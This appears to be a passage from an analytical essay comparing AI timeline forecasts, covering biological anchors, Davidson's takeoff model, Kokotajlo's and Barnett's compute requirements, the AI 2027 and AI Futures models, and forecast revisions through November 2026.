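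In AI research, at least, the actual share seems to be much higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. If capabilities improve twice as fast but physical compute does not grow faster, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He concludes that coding agents alone plausibly more than double a researcher's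 output.

Under Davidson's bottleneck formula with ρ at −0.5, AI must do between 54% and 90% of research tasks to produce a tenfold gain, and between 21% and 50% to produce a twofold gain. In his model, AI would be able to do 40% of research tasks at roughly 1e32 FLOP.

If Cotra's tenfold figure is about right, AI has passed that point with a training run that was probably 30 to 1,000 times smaller than the estimated requirement. Crox's lower requirement fits better. If full automation takes 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, as he assumed, AI can automate 20% of tasks at about 2e28 FLOP, and a run of 2e29 to 4e29 in the same units would automate somewhat more than a third. However, his central scenario was too cautious about the effect on overall progress, which AI barely speeds up before 2028. His aggressive scenario, with full automation by the end of 2026, was clearly too fast.

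Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI is speeding up research more than he expected, and that full automation is closer and approaching faster than he thought. He also takes the result as evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, in which extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The result doesn't rule out a limit at several times the present pace.

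The rest of the economy is harder to judge, because Davidson's 20% refers to what organisations could automate within a year, so what they have automated so far is only a lower bound. Lorica cautions that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. AI could therefore be past 50% in AI research but well short of 20% elsewhere. AI research would then be even easier to automate, relative to other work, than Davidson assumed.

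Davidson's 1e36 FLOP might still be consistent with this check if thinking time counts. He thought longer thinking could replace one to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Adding that to a run of 3e30 FLOP gives between 3e31 and 3e33, a range that includes his 20% mark. If thinking time is excluded and algorithms improved only as fast as Patel and Han measured, his threshold looks about three orders of magnitude too high. Faster algorithms, longer thinking and a lower threshold could each explain what AI can do in 2026, so we cannot tell from those capabilities whether Alexander or Schneider-Joseph has found the main error. It would help to know how much compute was used to train recent models, and to test how much 2020 algorithms would need to match them.

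## Scenario timelines that changed or replaced the requirement

Cotra's framework works with any estimate of the training requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, admired how the framework splits a forecast into hardware prices, spending, algorithmic progress and required compute, but he thought her estimate of the requirement was much too high. He argued that even someone who expected data to be the bottleneck could use the framework by entering a higher requirement.

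### Kokotajlo's 3e29 FLOP

Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, told a year-by-year story of the next five years of AI. He later said he wrote it with the biological anchors framework in mind and a median requirement of 3e29 FLOP. That is more than five orders of magnitude below Cotra's median of about 1e35, and a million times the 3e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3.

His case for a lower number starts from a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude). He asked what people could build with the algorithms of 2020 and a trillion times as much compute, and how likely the result was to be transformative. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is 3e35 FLOP, so under Cotra's distribution, the chance is slightly better than even. Judging by a poll, nearly all of his readers put the chance at 80% or more, though he later met some who didn't.

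A high probability that a trillion times GPT-3's compute would be enough greatly lowers the median estimate of the compute required. For example, if someone puts that probability at 90% and spreads it evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's compute, their median is about 1e30 FLOP, close to Kokotajlo's figure.

Kokotajlo admitted that the post hardly argued that the imagined systems would be transformative. His argument was to look at how AI was improving with scale and imagine the trend continuing. One critic thought the question important but complained that the examples only sounded big. A training run with 100 million evaluations is impressive, the critic said, but so is one with 10,000, and neither number is evidence of what the system could do. Kokotajlo also accepted that the scaling trends might break, as they arguably had for LSTMs, but a break after ten orders of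 magnitude would matter little to him because his median estimate of the requirement was only six.

When Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model, Kokotajlo replaced its training requirement of 1e36 with 3e29. He also suggested optionally doubling the return on software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better, and narrowing the effective FLOP gap from four orders of magnitude to two. In the result he reported, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress accelerates without limit in mid-2028.

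With a requirement of 3e29 FLOP, the gap almost has to be narrower than Davidson's. His gap would mean that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 3e25 FLOP, which is less than Gemini Ultra used in 2023. The 32% for 2026 has held up fairly well. Davidson's bottleneck formula implies 21% to 50% if AI has doubled researchers' output, though Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain would imply more. But this match can't confirm the 3e29 on its own, because the 32% apparently depends on changes to three inputs.

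### Barnett's direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett proposed a "direct approach" to estimating the requirement without using the brain. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing people can't distinguish from a human expert's, even over a passage as long as a scientific paper. Such a model could presumably do the intellectual work that goes into scientific papers.

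The calculation uses the scaling laws for pretraining loss. These split the loss into a part that no model could remove, because human text is partly unpredictable, and an avoidable part that shrinks as compute grows. The avoidable part also measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text. An ideal judge, who knew both distributions exactly, would gain that much evidence from each token on average. To reach odds of 10 to 1 that a model wrote the passage, the judge would need about

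tokens = ln(10) / avoidable loss

People are much worse judges than this, so Barnett multiplies the length by a factor for how much more text they need.

With the constants published for the Chinchilla scaling law, the avoidable loss is about 0.027 at 1e30 FLOP and 0.0045 at 1e35. An ideal judge would therefore need about 90 tokens to tell the model's text from human text at 1e30 FLOP, and about 500 at 1e35. If people need 20 times as much text (a number chosen only for illustration), a model trained with 1e35 FLOP could fool them for about 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the passage only 1.4 times as long, so modest changes in the required length or the multiplier for human judges change the estimate of required compute by several orders of magnitude.

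Barnett's central estimate was 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound. The method tends to overestimate the requirement, because an AI can be very useful before it can imitate an expert perfectly. When a reader pointed out that a distribution centred near 1e35 was ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4, Barnett agreed that it made sense to lower the distribution by a few orders of magnitude to account for this overestimate.

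OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 support that adjustment, since they hardly depended on a lower loss. The method also extends a scaling law about ten orders of magnitude beyond the data used to fit it. The method's advantage is that its data come from AI systems, so it doesn't rely on Cotra's assumptions about neurons and evolution.

Barnett had not put his estimate into Davidson's model, so Kokotajlo did. He got full automation in 2029 with a training requirement of 1e30 FLOP and in 2044 with 1e35. Doubling the return on software research changed the range to 2027 to 2033. The 2044 date looks too late, because Davidson's best-guess settings give the same year with a requirement ten times higher. Kokotajlo said he had modified several of the model's preset scenarios, so the later date may come from a more cautious one. The rest of the range fits Davidson's own simulations with a median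 requirement of 1e31 FLOP, which gave a median date of late 2033.

### What AI 2027 took from the framework

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI 2027* how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence within a few years. They say that trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes informed the story, but do not list biological anchors. In the AI Futures Project's forum version, Kokotajlo presents the scenario as the continuation of his 2021 story, which he had meant to carry through to AGI.

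In an online discussion, someone recalled a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo said he stood on Cotra's shoulders, and he replied that he does think of his work that way. He had changed each input in her spreadsheet to what he believed and got a median of around 2030. One critic asked why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and chosen the inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

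Another critic writes that Kokotajlo threw out the anchors, used his own estimates of the compute required, and then "allegedly" called Cotra's model the basis of AI 2027. Kokotajlo's own statement covers his work on timelines in general, not only AI 2027. A third reader told him that his models were obviously not built on Cotra's.

As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes in retrospect, the simpler of the scenario's two timeline models has no training requirement based on the brain. It extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete until AI reaches the level of a "superhuman coder". Such an AI would be as productive as a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. The scenario's takeoff model then estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and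 divides that time by how much AI speeds them up.

These models share effective compute and the research feedback loop with Davidson's, but they omit an important feature of his model, that a permanent increase in research effort raises the growth rate of software efficiency only temporarily. With his return of 1.25, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually makes software 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and the growth rate then returns to normal. In AI 2027's timeline model, an AI that permanently doubled the pace of research would permanently double the growth rate. The team said it had not noticed this assumption, though it almost certainly would have if it had adapted Davidson's equations directly.

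The team also published its scenario as a fast case. The single most likely year was 2027, but the medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

### A requirement based on coding tasks

The AI Futures Model, which replaced these calculations in December 2025, brings back a threshold in effective compute. Its designers argue that AI's measured performance is now better evidence for that threshold than the human brain. They use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes.

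The first target is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff. The designers choose a time horizon that they think such an AI would need. They then extrapolate how the horizon grows with effective compute and read off the compute at which it reaches that length. With steady growth, the calculation is

requirement = current effective compute × 10^(d × log₂(H / H₀))

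Here H₀ is the current horizon, H is the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and d is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute per doubling. Because the calculation starts from recent AI systems, it doesn't require converting an estimate from 2020 algorithms to newer ones, a step *GATE* got wrong.

But H is a guess, and Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month would be enough or it has to be 100 years. The designers also think the horizon should grow faster and faster, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The table shows how much the value of H and this acceleration matter for a hypothetical AI with a one-hour horizon, if the first doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

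| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Every doubling takes the same compute | Each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.2 orders of magnitude | 1.6 |
| 100 working years | 5.3 | 2.5 |

At growth of one order of magnitude a year, that is the difference between less than two years and more than five. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to steady growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster recent trend, in which the horizon doubles about every four months, the date is 2030.

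METR's measurements have problems too. The people who did the longer tasks to set the human times seem to have been more skilled than those who did the shorter ones. The fitting method can occasionally give an AI a lower horizon after it improves. Each doubling of the horizon also makes new tasks more expensive to build and time, so Kokotajlo feared that METR would have mostly given up by 2027.

Astral Codex Ten uses the same measurements to judge Cotra's horizons. It reports that the AI Futures team thought AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months for serious self-improvement, and concludes that her horizons of seconds, hours and years were all off by at least a factor of ten. This conflates Cotra's horizon, which is about feedback during training, with METR's, which is the length of a task that the finished model can complete. An AI could learn from short tasks and still manage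 long ones, as Cotra suggested.

Once AI can do the coding, the AI Futures Model tracks "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and the compute that experiments need, which limits how much extra coding helps. In the median case, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas in AI 2027's model each took about 30% less time than the one before. The doublings still get faster in 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations.

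*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE used Cotra's method for the requirement and added the automation of AI research. That describes Davidson's model well, but GATE includes only a weaker, indirect version of that automation. The designers give 2034 as the date in GATE and say that new data on compute and algorithms move Davidson's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Crox got a date in the late 2020s only by also lowering the requirement to 2e32 FLOP.

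They also praise the record of forecasts based on the brain, including those by Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Around 2000, Kurzweil forecast the late 2020s, which still looks good. But the praise is a little generous, because Moravec predicted 2010 and later changed his forecast to 2040.

With Lifland's settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than AI 2027's model with accelerating horizons. The weaker effect of early automation accounts for about two of those years. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiment compute, and other input changes each account for about a year. Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029, but he moved the date later, to 2030, to allow for what the model leaves out.

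### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his forecast again, moving his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also lowered the time horizon that the Automated Coder needs from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if each doubling takes four months, so more than half of the change in his forecast probably came from other evidence.

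By August, the team saw "huge weaknesses" in basing the requirement on time horizons, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two more ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They preferred uplift, and assume in a simple version that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

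months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

Estimates of the current uplift vary a lot. METR's experiment found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which may well be an overestimate. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029 and an uplift of 4 moves it to about September 2027. These dates are only 20 months apart, a small range for such different measurements. Uplift is a better measure than the time horizon in this respect, because people disagree less about the value AI has to reach.

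The three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The methods are less independent than they appear, because each one only sets the requirement, and the same model then forecasts how quickly effective compute reaches it. The team's overall medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts much more than any of these adjustments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is AI's 80% share of the doubling that METR found (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of this speedup by November.

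All the forecasters in the update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This second milestone, which they call TED-AI, is the closest to Davidson's AGI.

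Most of their new methods skip the training requirement and extrapolate AI's contribution to research directly:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in researchers' output continue | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks continue | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
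| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the last method, Lifland and colleagues discard the whole run when it contradicts the evidence, which is the standard update that Davidson avoided in his Monte Carlo analysis. This is statistically sounder but leaves very few runs, so the February date comes from the extreme edge of a model that had just failed to predict the main result. The date moves later when they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. They tried to work out why the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so the simple extrapolations are probably more reliable.

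Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to inferring general ability from progress in AI research. METR measured progress in automating AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt that such progress would quickly produce expert-level AI in fields where data are hard to collect. He also thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. His first point is a strong objection to the 35% to 65%, especially as the AI Futures team calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. It does little to weaken the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

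The dates in the final table are for different targets. An Automated Coder could arrive years before AI that can do all cognitive work, so an early date for the first doesn't contradict a late date for the second. The requirements also use different base years, so the FLOP figures aren't directly comparable.

| Work | Requirement | Source of the requirement | Target | Base year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
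| Biological anchors report (2020) | About 1e35 FLOP | Brains and evolution | Transformative AI | 2020 | About 2050 |
| Kokotajlo's story (2021) | 3e29 FLOP | His view of what 2020 algorithms could do at scale | Transformative AI | 2020 | Mid-2028, in Davidson's model with other changes |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | 1e36 FLOP | Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold | All cognitive tasks | 2020 | 2044 |
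| Barnett's direct approach (2023) | 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP | Language-model scaling laws | Transformative AI | 2022 | 2029 to 2044, in Davidson's model |
| GATE (2025) | 1e36.5 FLOP | Cotra's report | All tasks in the economy | 2025 | 2034 |
| Crox's update (2025) | 2e32 FLOP | Guess at what AI could automate in 2024 | All cognitive tasks | 2022 | Late 2028 |
| AI 2027's simpler timeline model (2025) | No FLOP threshold | Length of coding tasks | Superhuman coder | None | January 2027 or September 2028 |
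| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Effective compute at a chosen time horizon | METR's time horizons | Automated Coder | Same units as current AI | 2029, with Kokotajlo's settings |
| Q3.5 update (November 2026) | None in most methods | AI's measured effect on research | Superhuman AI Researcher | None | 2027 |
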